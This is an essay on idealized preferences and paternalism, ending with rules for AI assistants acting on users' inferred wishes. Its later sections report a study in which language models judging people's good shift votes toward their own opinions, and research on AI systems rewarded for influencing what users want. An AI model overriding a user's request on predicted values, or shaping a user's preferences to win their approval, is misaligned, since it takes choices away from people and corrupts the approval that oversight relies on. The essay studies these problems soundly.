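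Brännmark doesn't regard this as a defect. He thinks it makes sense for people to work out what freedom or companionship means to them as they go along, and that we probably wouldn't consider someone wise if they had settled it all in advance.

Brännmark thinks the problem arises before idealization begins. To purify a person's preferences, someone must first describe that person as having a definite set of them, which already makes the person more like the idealized self than real people are. He calls the assumption that the answer must already exist somewhere inside the person a "myth of the hidden". Infante and colleagues instead find a problem at the end of the process, when their SuperReasoner has finished idealizing and still has no ranking of cake and fruit.

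Brännmark's argument seems stronger about the way of idealizing than about the starting point. He concedes that a person may have definite dispositions to form particular preferences in response to particular stimuli, but objects that these dispositions depend on the biases that idealization is meant to remove. But Yudkowsky's AI would start from a readout of Fred's brain, not a list of his preferences, and could simulate him, biases included, through any course of education. There might well be a fact about what Fred would end up wanting after each course, but those facts wouldn't determine which course the AI should use.

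### The piano and the boat

Suppose Fred's education will include a year at a music school and a year on a sailing ship, and today he cares equally little about music and the sea. The first year will affect how he experiences the second. If he starts with music, he learns to sit still and listen, and then finds the ship unpleasantly wet and noisy. If he starts at sea, he gets used to open air and company, and then finds the practice rooms cramped and lonely.

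Let *w* be the weight he gives to music and 1 − *w* the weight he gives to sailing. Suppose the first year moves *w* by 0.2 toward whatever he is doing, and the second year moves it back by only 0.1, because he now judges everything by the tastes he has acquired.

| Order | *w* today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, then sailing | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Sailing, then music | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

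Both Freds have now spent a year at each, and one wants a piano while the other wants a boat. We can suppose that they know the same facts, reason equally well, and stand by their rankings after thinking carefully about both years.

A helper who could predict both outcomes perfectly still couldn't say which of the two today's Fred "really" wants, because no further fact about him would settle it. Averaging the two Freds' weights gives 0.5, the weight he started with. If the helper decides that music should come first, she has in effect chosen the piano for him, even if she meant only to educate him.

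Some learning does not depend on order like this. It makes no difference whether Fred hears which box holds the diamond before or after he hears tomorrow's weather forecast. Railton's condition about the order of changes in belief is easily met when the changes concern only where things are or what they cause, but it is much harder to meet when an experience also affects how a person will respond to the next.

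### Comparing lives from the inside

One way to avoid choosing an order would be to give a single informed self firsthand knowledge of every life open to the person and let that self compare those lives. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati, who criticized informed-desire theories in the mid-1990s, both doubt that any one self could do this.

Sobel considers how the informed self could come to know the lives it is comparing. Reading descriptions of them isn't enough, because some of what matters about a life is what it is like to live it. But if the informed self lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how it experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives modern society offers. Someone who has already been a film director and a banker can't find out what the Amish woman's life is like for her, because that depends partly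 on never having known anything else.

The informed self could instead forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. This keeps earlier lives from affecting how she experiences later ones. But one person still has to look back on all of them at once, and someone who remembers being a banker no longer sees the Amish life as the Amish woman did.

Rosati objects that a person always has some particular character, which affects what they notice and what moves them. A shy, orderly judge will remember a year of parties differently from a bold, restless one, even if both remember every minute. Giving the judge a character therefore favors some lives over others, but a judge without any character would have no basis for caring about one life more than another.

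These objections don't apply to many choices. To advise Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus has to know how an upset stomach feels and how it feels to recover, and one person can easily remember both. Sobel and Rosati have a much stronger case when the options are whole careers, religions or ways of life. Those are also the choices where a wiser self's advice would be most useful.

### Choices that change the judge

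*Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015) quotes the philosopher L. A. Paul's definitions of two ways an experience can change the person who has to evaluate it. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone "something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience", and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself.

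Paul's example of the first is tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that you can't learn what durian tastes like from people who have eaten it, who might say that it smells like dead rats. Still, the first bite mostly reveals how your tongue and brain already respond to durian, so you would naturally say that you found out whether you like it. If a helper could predict that you would find it revolting and kept it off your plate, they would be correcting means, provided you didn't want to try it for the adventure.

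Personal transformation is more like the case of the man and his dog, and the two kinds of transformation often occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which teaches people what love is like and changes what they care about. A perfect prediction helps less here than in the durian case. If a woman doesn't want children but would be devoted to a child once she had one, a helper who knew this for certain would still have to decide whether to serve her current preferences or the ones she would have as a mother.

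Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be. Someone who values that discovery for its own sake already has an end that a helper can serve, while someone who would rather stay as they are has a different end.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find that the chooser's own judgment gives no unique answer in life-changing decisions, the same problem Sunstein had met with Mary's insurance. They think a standard of welfare might still provide a unique answer, although it may be hard to find a common scale for such different lives.

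It might seem safe to act when people would approve of a nudge both before and after it changed them. Cardiff University's *Nudging for Changing Selves* describes a case in which even this goes wrong. A person now values becoming a parent a great deal and remaining childless slightly less, and would keep these values if they stayed childless. As a parent, they would value parenthood dramatically less than they do now, and childlessness less still. With invented numbers, the case looks like this:

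| Who is judging | Being a parent | Being childless |
|---|---|---|
| The person now | 10 | 9 |
| The person, if childless | 10 | 9 |
| The person, if a parent | 3 | 2 |

Anyone who nudges this person into parenthood can expect gratitude at both times, because parenthood scores higher in every row. But the nudge leads to a life the person values at 3 while living it, when they could have had one they valued at 9.

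The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who wants a better test for such nudges, starts from his theory that a person should decide by combining the values of their past, present and future selves. In a simplified version, if the present self has a weight of *k* and the future self has the rest, parenthood scores 10*k* + 3(1 − *k*) and childlessness scores 9 whatever *k* is, so parenthood wins only if *k* is more than about 0.86. This explains what seems wrong with the nudge, but it requires us to compare how strongly different selves value things and to decide how much each self counts. A person could set these weights for themselves, but a helper who sets them is deciding how much of the person's present ends to give up for the sake of later ones.

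Not every nudge changes the preferences by which a person judges it. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes Sugden as saying that the doctor who stresses the benefits of Thomas's operation is directing Thomas's attention, not changing his preferences. Having a child, by contrast, changes more than what a person attends to.

### Trying to acquire a value

So far we have treated people as either having an end or lacking it, but people sometimes work toward caring about something. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet value the music as she hopes to, so she gets herself through the concerts with smaller incentives, such as a good grade or a promised piece of chocolate. But she would be disappointed to leave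 with only the grade, because she has an inkling that there is something in the music she can't yet hear.

Callard uses aspiration to answer a puzzle about how people could create their own values. If a new value follows from values someone already has, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, acquiring it seems to be something that happens to the person rather than something they do. Callard reverses the usual order of explanation. A student's efforts to appreciate music make sense because of the music lover she is trying to become, whose understanding of music will justify them, and not because of the wants she had at the start.

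If Fred has never thought about music, a helper who brings him a piano is replacing his end. If he has signed up for lessons and is struggling to stay awake at concerts, the piano serves an end he has today, even though he still finds diamonds more exciting. The helper may know better than he does where the lessons will lead, which makes aspiration the best case for acting on values that a person doesn't fully hold yet.

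The case is also limited, because the aspirant must already have begun to aspire. An extrapolator that discovers what Fred could come to love hasn't thereby discovered what he aspires to. Callard also treats learning to value something as the aspirant's own work, so a helper who gave the student a pill that made her adore Mozart overnight would bypass the process by which she was making the value hers. And the student's aim is still indistinct. She may finish the class loving opera and bored by symphonies, and nobody could have inferred that preference from the inkling she began with.

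### Which idealized self has authority

Carlsmith used to think, as a best guess, that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. He now doubts that this picks out anything definite. If a person were like a simple robot with its goal stored in one place in its memory, a helper could read the goal, hold it fixed and add as much knowledge as they liked. In the earlier notation, *p* would change while *u* stayed the same. Carlsmith thinks people have no such separate goal. Our beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealization was supposed to untangle them. We can't require the idealized self to keep our values, because on this theory we don't know what they are until the idealization is over.

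He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons that today's Joe can't understand. The alternative is a field of happy puppies, which today's Joe likes very much. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may be seeing something precious, or he may have become an alien who started out as Joe.

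To decide whether reflection finds values or makes new ones, we need to distinguish idealization from brainwashing. Nobody would trust a self produced by a blow to the head, but Carlsmith describes harder cases. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists, who then say that it opened their eyes. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether their fully informed self would have read it.

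Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure, and finds problems with each:

- **A procedure that is best in itself.** Full information is the obvious candidate. It corrects mistakes about means, but if the facts we know can't tell us what to want for its own sake, all the other facts may not tell us either.
- **The procedure the person now prefers.** This is close to Yudkowsky's answer. But people may be torn about procedures just as they are about everything else, and some would choose one that kept them ignorant for good.
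- **The procedure the idealized self would prefer.** This is circular, and too easy to satisfy. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

One of Carlsmith's readers suggests improving oneself in small steps, with each slightly improved self choosing the next step. Carlsmith agrees that this is sensible in practice, and it avoids sudden jumps to a galaxy Joe. But it doesn't solve the problem of the piano and the boat, because Fred might approve of every small step toward either one.

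Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have only as much authority as we choose to give them, and that each of us has to take some responsibility for creating the person we become. If he is right, Fred can decide to defer to the self who studied music first, and a helper who follows that decision serves one of Fred's ends. But if Fred hasn't decided, a helper who picks that self for him is making Fred's choice rather than reporting what Fred wants.

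### The hope of convergence

None of this would matter much in practice if every reasonable way of idealizing a person gave the same result. Railton's theory gives some reason to hope so, because what Lonnie-Plus, the informed Lonnie, wants for the actual Lonnie depends on lasting facts about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. These facts are the same whatever Lonnie-Plus learns first, so different versions of him should tend to give similar advice.

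In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. He points out that moral arguments often lead people to agree, at least when they are willing to listen, and that many disagreements that once seemed hopeless have disappeared. Where disagreements persist, he suspects that one side has failed to reflect, perhaps because it defers to an authority or to tradition.

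People may agree after arguing because they have influenced one another, not because the arguments were good, and the same is true of the agreement Yudkowsky hopes for. It is also unclear how far such agreement would extend. People who agree that slavery is wrong may still weigh pleasure and health differently, and a person can reflect very thoroughly without discovering whether to buy a piano or a boat.

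Even complete convergence wouldn't show that reflection found ends that were already there. Suppose everyone who spends a month in a bliss-producing machine comes out wanting nothing else, regardless of the order in which they did other things. They would all share an end that none of them had before. The woman who gives up sugar in her tea is a milder case, since almost any route that included a month without sugar would lead her to prefer it unsweetened. Convergence therefore shows only that the process is reliable, although divergence is good evidence that the end wasn't there already.

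A more modest way to use convergence is to act only where every reasonable idealized self agrees. Carlsmith thinks this allows some firm conclusions. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do either, even though those versions disagree about much else. Under this rule, a helper would buy Fred neither the piano nor the boat, but could protect his health and savings, which both later Freds would want. The helper could even give him the diamond, since today's Fred wants it and either later Fred could sell it.

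Brännmark similarly proposes that means paternalists stop trying to infer each person's true preferences and instead promote goods that help with nearly any plan of life, such as health, income and liberty. He takes the idea of these primary goods from the political philosopher John Rawls. He adds that damage to them often accumulates unnoticed. For example, one bowl of salty snacks makes no real difference to anyone's heart, so the risk of a heart attack never enters into the decision to eat it.

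Brännmark's proposal avoids the need to know Fred's ranking, but it still requires some ranking. Pleasure isn't on the usual lists of primary goods, so Brännmark weighs better health mainly against lost liberty and autonomy. A smoker who gives pleasure a weight of 0.7 would object that this leaves out most of what he cares about. A helper who acts only on agreement among Fred's possible selves has a related problem, because those selves could all agree on something that today's Fred rejects. The rule therefore works best when added to the requirement that the helper serve an end the person already has.

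### People who see that their choices conflict

Experiments can show what ordinary people do when they reconsider their choices, though not what an infinitely patient self would want. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people regard their own inconsistencies as errors. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, completed three stages.

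In the first stage, participants saw abstract rules for choosing between lotteries and decided whether to have each rule applied to their choices or to choose for themselves. Six were standard principles of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C must pick A again when C is no longer available. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included six unappealing reversals of these principles to catch people who would accept any rule an experimenter showed them. Participants accepted the standard principles about 85% of the time and the reversals about 10%. Their payment could depend on these decisions, so they had a reason to make them carefully.

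In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between actual lotteries. Accepting a principle did not make people noticeably better at following it. People who had accepted a principle violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. The participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. The table shows what they did, with a few mixed responses left out.

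| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Choose the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore options you wouldn't pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Ignore what two lotteries have in common | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better odds throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| The reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

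Much of this looks like a correction of means. The participants had endorsed the principles before they knew they would break them, so the standard was their own and predated the reflection. When they reconciled their choices with a rule, they favored the rule over their choices 79% of the time for the standard principles but only 36% of the time for the reversed rules.

Even so, the participants did more than uncover a hidden ranking. Someone who picks A from three lotteries, then B when only A and B are left, can become consistent by choosing A both times or B both times. The principle rules out the combination but doesn't determine which choice to change. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all to follow it. That person may have had hardly any preference before using the rule to form one.

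When Savage changed his mind about Allais's gambles, he followed the principle that a choice between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common. Participants whose choices conflicted with this principle changed their choices to fit it in only about a third of cases. They dropped the principle in about a sixth and left the conflict unresolved in nearly half. This supports Infante and colleagues, who denied that Savage's solution was the only right one.

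But the conflicts people leave standing may not always reflect what they want. Participants left conflicts standing most often for the rule of choosing the option with better odds throughout. Someone who breaks that rule accepts worse chances of winning money for nothing in return, and it is hard to think of an end this serves. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether participants disagreed with the rule in those cases or didn't see how it applied, and they find some signs of fatigue.

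An online version with 500 participants used only the principle that Savage followed and its reversal. Participants who had broken the principle changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, and those who had broken the reversed rule changed theirs to fit it just as often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that people online were paying less attention. Whatever the reason, some people will revise their choices to match any rule they have ticked, so a revision alone doesn't prove that the person has found an error.

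### Students who think about eating meat

People in the lottery experiment compared their choices with principles they had already accepted, whereas an ethics class gives people new arguments about what to care about. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read a ten-page article arguing against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms. The other group did the same with material about giving to charity. Schwitzgebel predicted that the class would change what students said but not what they ate, while his co-authors expected it to change both.

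Discussing meat changed both the students' opinions and their purchases. About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold that excluded most small snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Many students seem to have eaten a little less meat, but few if any became vegetarians.

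In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) found similar results in three more classes. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 42%, with no change in a comparison group. The teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the first study were all vegetarians, so this time the researchers used assistants with varied diets. They also showed the video to only half the students, and it made no detectable difference to opinions.

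Whether to eat meat is a question about animals more than about the student's own good, but the distinction between means and ends still applies. A student who already hated cruelty and then learned how farmers keep pigs has had a belief corrected. Another student may have known about the pigs and come to care more about them, which is a change of ends. The studies can't separate the two, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that facts and arguments, emotion, and the example of other people could each have had an effect. They think most of the students had probably met arguments about vegetarianism before. If so, at least some of the change was more likely in how much the students cared about animals than in what they believed about farms.

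Other results from the first study fit this interpretation. Thinking factory-farmed meat unethical was only weakly correlated (−0.13) with the share of students' purchases that contained meat, which would be odd if they had all simply learned a fact and drawn the conclusion. After the same reading, agreement also varied by teaching assistant, from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's. Differences between the students may explain some of this variation, but it is what we would expect if Fred's conclusions depended on who taught him.

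Reflection didn't reliably move people toward the argument's conclusion. The charity group had read an article condemning spending on luxuries, yet afterwards they were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid it. Perhaps they resented the criticism, or perhaps they had realized how much they would have to give up. Only the second explanation would make the change a corrected belief about how much generosity requires.

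The result also depends on when we ask. In the first meat study, the effect seemed to last for at least several weeks, but the receipts ended too soon to show whether it continued. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe another study, by Jalil and colleagues, that followed 215 economics students for a whole academic year. After a class on the climate and health effects of meat, the share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to about 54%, but by the end of the year it was roughly back to its starting level. An extrapolator that relied on what these students would want a week after the class would have ordered them less meat than one that relied on what they would want the following summer.

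## Rules for keeping an AI system on the means side

An AI assistant that acts on inferred wishes usually has to act before its user has finished reflecting. Suppose a traveler asks an assistant to book him the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The lowest fare is $60, but he has overlooked that airline's $45 charge for a suitcase. Another airline charges $85 with a suitcase included. Then a consultant with two young children asks the same assistant to plan an eighty-hour working week. From her messages and calendar, the assistant predicts that on reflection she would value time with her family more than she does now.

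If the assistant takes both requests literally, the traveler pays $105 for a trip he could have had for $85. If it acts on everything it predicts, the consultant gets a fifty-hour week she didn't ask for. A good rule would let the assistant correct the traveler's request without overriding the consultant's.

### Act only on clear misunderstandings

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, defines a mistake without relying on what people "truly" prefer. He wants to avoid the circular reasoning of identifying mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, then inferring true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. In his definition, a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions. First, the person's understanding of the options and their outcomes conflicts with the information available to them, which he calls characterization failure. Second, they would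 have picked another available option without that failure. The second condition is needed because people can choose the right thing for the wrong reason. Norma wrongly thinks the yellow box holds bananas when it holds pears, but if she prefers pears to apples, she should still get the yellow box.

The traveler meets both conditions if the fee was on the booking page and he is bringing a suitcase. If he is bringing only a small backpack, he has still overlooked the fee, but $60 is still the best price for him, so the assistant should book it. The assistant doesn't need to know why he missed the fee. Bernheim likewise thinks it is enough to know that Norma forgot about the pears, without knowing that she expected bananas.

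Taken literally, the definition leaves out facts that the user had no access to. If the assistant learns from a trade newsletter that the cheap airline is about to collapse, the traveler hasn't misread anything. But the assistant can tell him, which makes the fact available to him too.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends Bernheim's approach and adds that the burden of proof for setting aside someone's choice should be high. When a person's choices vary with the context and no misunderstanding explains why, Thoma would treat each choice as a permissible way of combining the person's desires, and leave it indeterminate which option is better for them. Their desires may be too imprecise to determine this, or there may be too little evidence. In either case, she thinks it is better to leave the question open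 than to override a choice on weak evidence.

The consultant may have misunderstood something as well. A week has 168 hours, so 80 hours of work and 56 of sleep leave 32 for everything else, including meals and travel. If she expects to be home for dinner every evening, the assistant can show her that the plan doesn't allow it. But the prediction that she would come to value her family more is not evidence that she has misunderstood anything. Her records may not show why she works so much. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that putting a career before relationships looks the same in someone's choices whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure.

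Such a prediction can go wrong, as in Bernheim's example of an economist who notices that a man called Norman never orders salad and theorizes that he really prefers salad but avoids it out of habit. If no setting would get Norman to order one, Bernheim suspects that the economist invented the hidden preference. The prediction about the consultant has the same weakness if she has never chosen her family over work. If she sometimes keeps Sundays free and sometimes doesn't, Thoma's standard doesn't settle whether she prefers family or work, and the assistant should plan the week she asked for.

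However, the rule has a loophole, because Bernheim allows that people can misjudge how an option will make them feel. A system could claim that the consultant misjudges how much she will miss her children, and could describe almost any predicted change of heart as a similar misjudgment. Only the burden of proving a mistake prevents this. Her later regret wouldn't be proof, because it may come from a change in what she wants. If Norma says "I would have been happier with apples", that doesn't prove she made a mistake, but it does if she says she had forgotten about the pears.

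### Act only on what the user would accept

Another rule would let the assistant act whenever the user would readily agree after hearing the reason. This is close to the short distance that Yudkowsky recommends for friends. The traveler would agree to the $85 fare as soon as he heard about the suitcase, so the assistant could book it without asking. It could also avoid the failing airline without first telling him about it.

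For the consultant, the answer depends on the explanation. Hearing that she will have 32 hours left might not move her, but she might give in after ten minutes of photographs of her children and quotations from dying people who wished they had worked less, all of which could be true. So the rule has to say what counts as explaining. It could require the system to give her a short, accurate statement that includes the case for working eighty hours, and time to think it over. That would exclude the photographs, but she might still agree because the conversation had changed how much weight she gives to her family.

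The assistant also has to predict whether she would agree, since under this rule it doesn't ask. Its prediction may reflect its own views more than hers, as happened with the people who restricted others' choices in the experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, found signs of this in language models. They took their terms from political theory, in which a delegate votes as the constituents would and a trustee votes as the representative judges best. They used a language model to write 100 biographies of imaginary Americans, then had four models vote on policies on these people's behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person in each of six five-year periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, the researchers totaled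 the scores for each vote as

*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅

and the option with the higher total won. When *α* is 1, benefits in thirty years count as much as benefits now.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without giving it a biography. The table shows how often the votes matched that opinion on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage. The trustee votes in the table give heavy weight to the long term. The figures for groups of voters are averages across the models.

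| | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all voters | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet, all voters | 57% | 72% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

When the models judged what was best for people, their votes mostly shifted toward the models' own opinions, and shifted furthest for the people who disagreed most with the models. For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On five topics where experts largely agree, this shift usually brought the votes closer to expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' agreement with experts across the five topics rose from 68% to 87%.

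Some of the movement on contested policies may have been correct. Universal healthcare might well benefit a poor voter who opposes it, and the small drop among Democrats shows that the models weren't simply repeating their own opinions. We can't tell from the study, because the voters were imaginary and nobody could ask them. A vote also affects other people, unlike most of what a personal assistant does. The models are now old, and newer ones may predict people better. But the two larger models moved further from the delegates' votes than the two smaller ones, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

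The view that family matters more than work is conventional, and a model may well hold it by default. The assistant would need evidence from the consultant herself before attributing that view to her.

### Tell the user and leave the choice

Thoma thinks evidence about people's mistakes is hard to get "short of talking to the agent". Economists who study thousands of shoppers can't easily talk to each of them, but an assistant can talk to its user. It could tell the traveler that the $60 flight comes to $105 with a suitcase and ask which flight he wants. It could plan the consultant's eighty hours and mention that this leaves her 32 hours.

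Thoma also raises a doubt about means paternalism that favors telling people over acting for them. If we defer to people even when they are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, she asks, why not also defer when they are wrong about the means? One answer is that the traveler would want the correction, but asking him takes only a few seconds and would confirm that he does.

Sunstein's proposals for AI also leave the choice with the user. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he argued that choice engines could save people money and time and spare them illness by reducing "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he added that the engines might take account of harm to others and nudge, or even require, consumers to do the same. In his latest work, *Liberal AI*, he argues that the engines can respect people's dignity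 and autonomy. Because people care about different things, he wants them to keep considerable freedom of choice even where internalities exist. He also warns that the engines might deceive or manipulate people, and says that illiberal AI is already in use.

The internality is easy to identify in the traveler's case, since overlooking the fee costs his future self $20. But the consultant's lost evenings leave her future self worse off overall only if they will matter more to her than what she gains from the work, and a choice engine that counts them as an internality already assumes that they will.

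The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of Sunstein's paper, develops this objection. Sunstein's engines steer people toward what they would choose with adequate information and no biases, but in practice the engine must decide whether a given choice shows a bias or a preference. The essay also draws on Mill's idea that people develop judgment, like muscles, by using it to make choices. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years can still opt out, but may no longer be able to judge when to do so.

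The Cosmos Institute cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on exams taken without it. The study covers schoolwork, and the skill of deciding how to live may not deteriorate in the same way. The worry is also much less serious for finding baggage fees, since few people value that skill. It is more serious for the consultant, who will have to decide how much to work many times in her life.

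AI companies' published rules for their own models are closest to this approach. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice a concern about how a user wants something done, but should then help in that way. The constitution also asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to point out briefly when a request may conflict with a user's long-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once the user understands.

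Under either set of rules, the consultant would probably get her eighty-hour plan with a short comment. Anthropic does appeal to what users would want on reflection, but for the narrower purpose of deciding which kinds of reliance on Claude are acceptable. By that standard, a programmer who just wants working code needn't sit through a lesson. Here the extrapolated preference limits the system's effect on the user without replacing the user's request.

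Telling people and leaving the choice with them has its own problems. The traveler may have hired an assistant to avoid such questions, and if it asks about every fee, it saves him little work. The assistant also has to choose what to mention. If it reminds the consultant of her children but not of the promotion she is working toward, it draws her attention to one of her ends, as the fuel-economy label did for car buyers. Repeating the same reminder every Monday would put more pressure on her than giving it once.

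### Let the user choose the procedure beforehand

The user could instead decide in advance when the assistant may depart from a request. *Positive Alignment*, a paper by researchers from several universities and leading AI companies, contrasts "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition". Users consent to guidance when they ask a system to help them act on the goals that matter most to them, and guidance becomes imposition when someone else sets or enforces those goals. People who just want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one. The paper compares good guidance to the advice of a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to the client.

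This works very well for the traveler. He can tell the assistant once that "cheapest" means the lowest total price with a suitcase, and it can then book the $85 flight without asking. It is serving an end he described himself, and he can catch a mistake by comparing the receipt with his instruction.

The consultant could give a standing instruction too. In a quiet month, she might tell the assistant not to plan more than fifty hours a week, even if she later asks for more. When she asks for eighty in a busy month, it has to follow either the earlier instruction or the later one. If she can cancel the limit immediately, it is only a reminder, but otherwise the assistant is holding her to a decision she may have good reason to change, such as a sick colleague or a debt. She could reduce the problem by having any cancellation take effect a day later, which would stop an impulsive request but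 not a considered one.

A fifty-hour limit is at least definite. If she had told the assistant to plan whatever she would want on reflection, it would again have to predict her values, and her permission wouldn't make that prediction more accurate. She would also be choosing from procedures designed by a company, and many users would probably keep the default. Their consent would then be no more informative than Mary's contentment with whichever insurance plan she was given.

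### When the system produces the endorsement

All these rules rely to some degree on what users would choose, accept or authorize, which an assistant can change by talking to them every day. Suppose the consultant now gives her family a weight of 0.4 and her work 0.6, and prefers a shorter week only when the weight on her family is above 0.5. One assistant plans the eighty hours and keeps her absorbed in her projects, and after a year the weight on her family has fallen to 0.3. Another protects her evenings and often brings up her children, and the weight rises to 0.6. She would approve of the long week in the first case and the short week in the second, so either assistant could cite her approval as proof that it had understood her.

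*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this problem using a formal model in which a person's preferences can change and the system's actions can influence them. Most methods for training AI systems assume that preferences stay fixed, and Carroll and colleagues show that such methods can end up rewarding a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Changing how far ahead the system plans solves only part of the problem. They also compare eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change, and find that every one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

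Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment* that one of the cautious definitions accepts a way of acting only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but often little else would. The assistant couldn't plan either week for the consultant, because she would object to the short week if she cared mostly about work and to the long one if she cared mostly about family.

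Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One of their conditions is that the person should endorse the whole course of events when looking back from the end. Both of the consultant's assistants would meet this condition, so Kanwal and Tran also limit how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a baseline such as minimal intervention.

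The choice of baseline can decide which assistant is acceptable. Suppose, to simplify, that the limit is a change of 0.15 over the year.

| Family's weight after a year without an assistant | Change from the work-focused assistant (0.3) | Change from the family-focused assistant (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1, within the limit | 0.2, over the limit |
| 0.5 | 0.2, over the limit | 0.1, within the limit |

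Only the work-focused assistant passes if the consultant would have stayed as she was, and only the family-focused one passes if she would have come to care more about her children anyway as they grew. But nobody can observe what she would have been like without an assistant. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

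They also propose that a system should avoid creating conflict between a person's different layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values. In their example, which resembles the consultant's case, someone works to support a family, but the work grows until it harms the family, so the person may need to revise the goal of earning more. If the consultant works to support a family, a shorter week could be a better means to that end. If she works long hours because she loves the work, the conflict is between two things she values for their own sake, and an assistant that removes the conflict by weakening one of those values has changed her ends.

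Under another of their conditions, the system shouldn't increase factual errors that shape what people want, and it may help reduce them where there is reliable evidence. The condition applies to errors of fact and not to moral disagreement, which makes it similar to acting on clear misunderstandings.

These proposals are still far from a working safeguard. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent the reasons behind people's values, so that the systems can distinguish changes a person would endorse after deliberation from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. They describe such models as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

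The problem mostly doesn't arise for the traveler, because the airline will charge $45 for the suitcase whatever he comes to want. For the consultant, the best evidence is probably what she said about work and family before the assistant had much influence on her. But someone who has relied on an assistant since childhood may never have formed a view without one.
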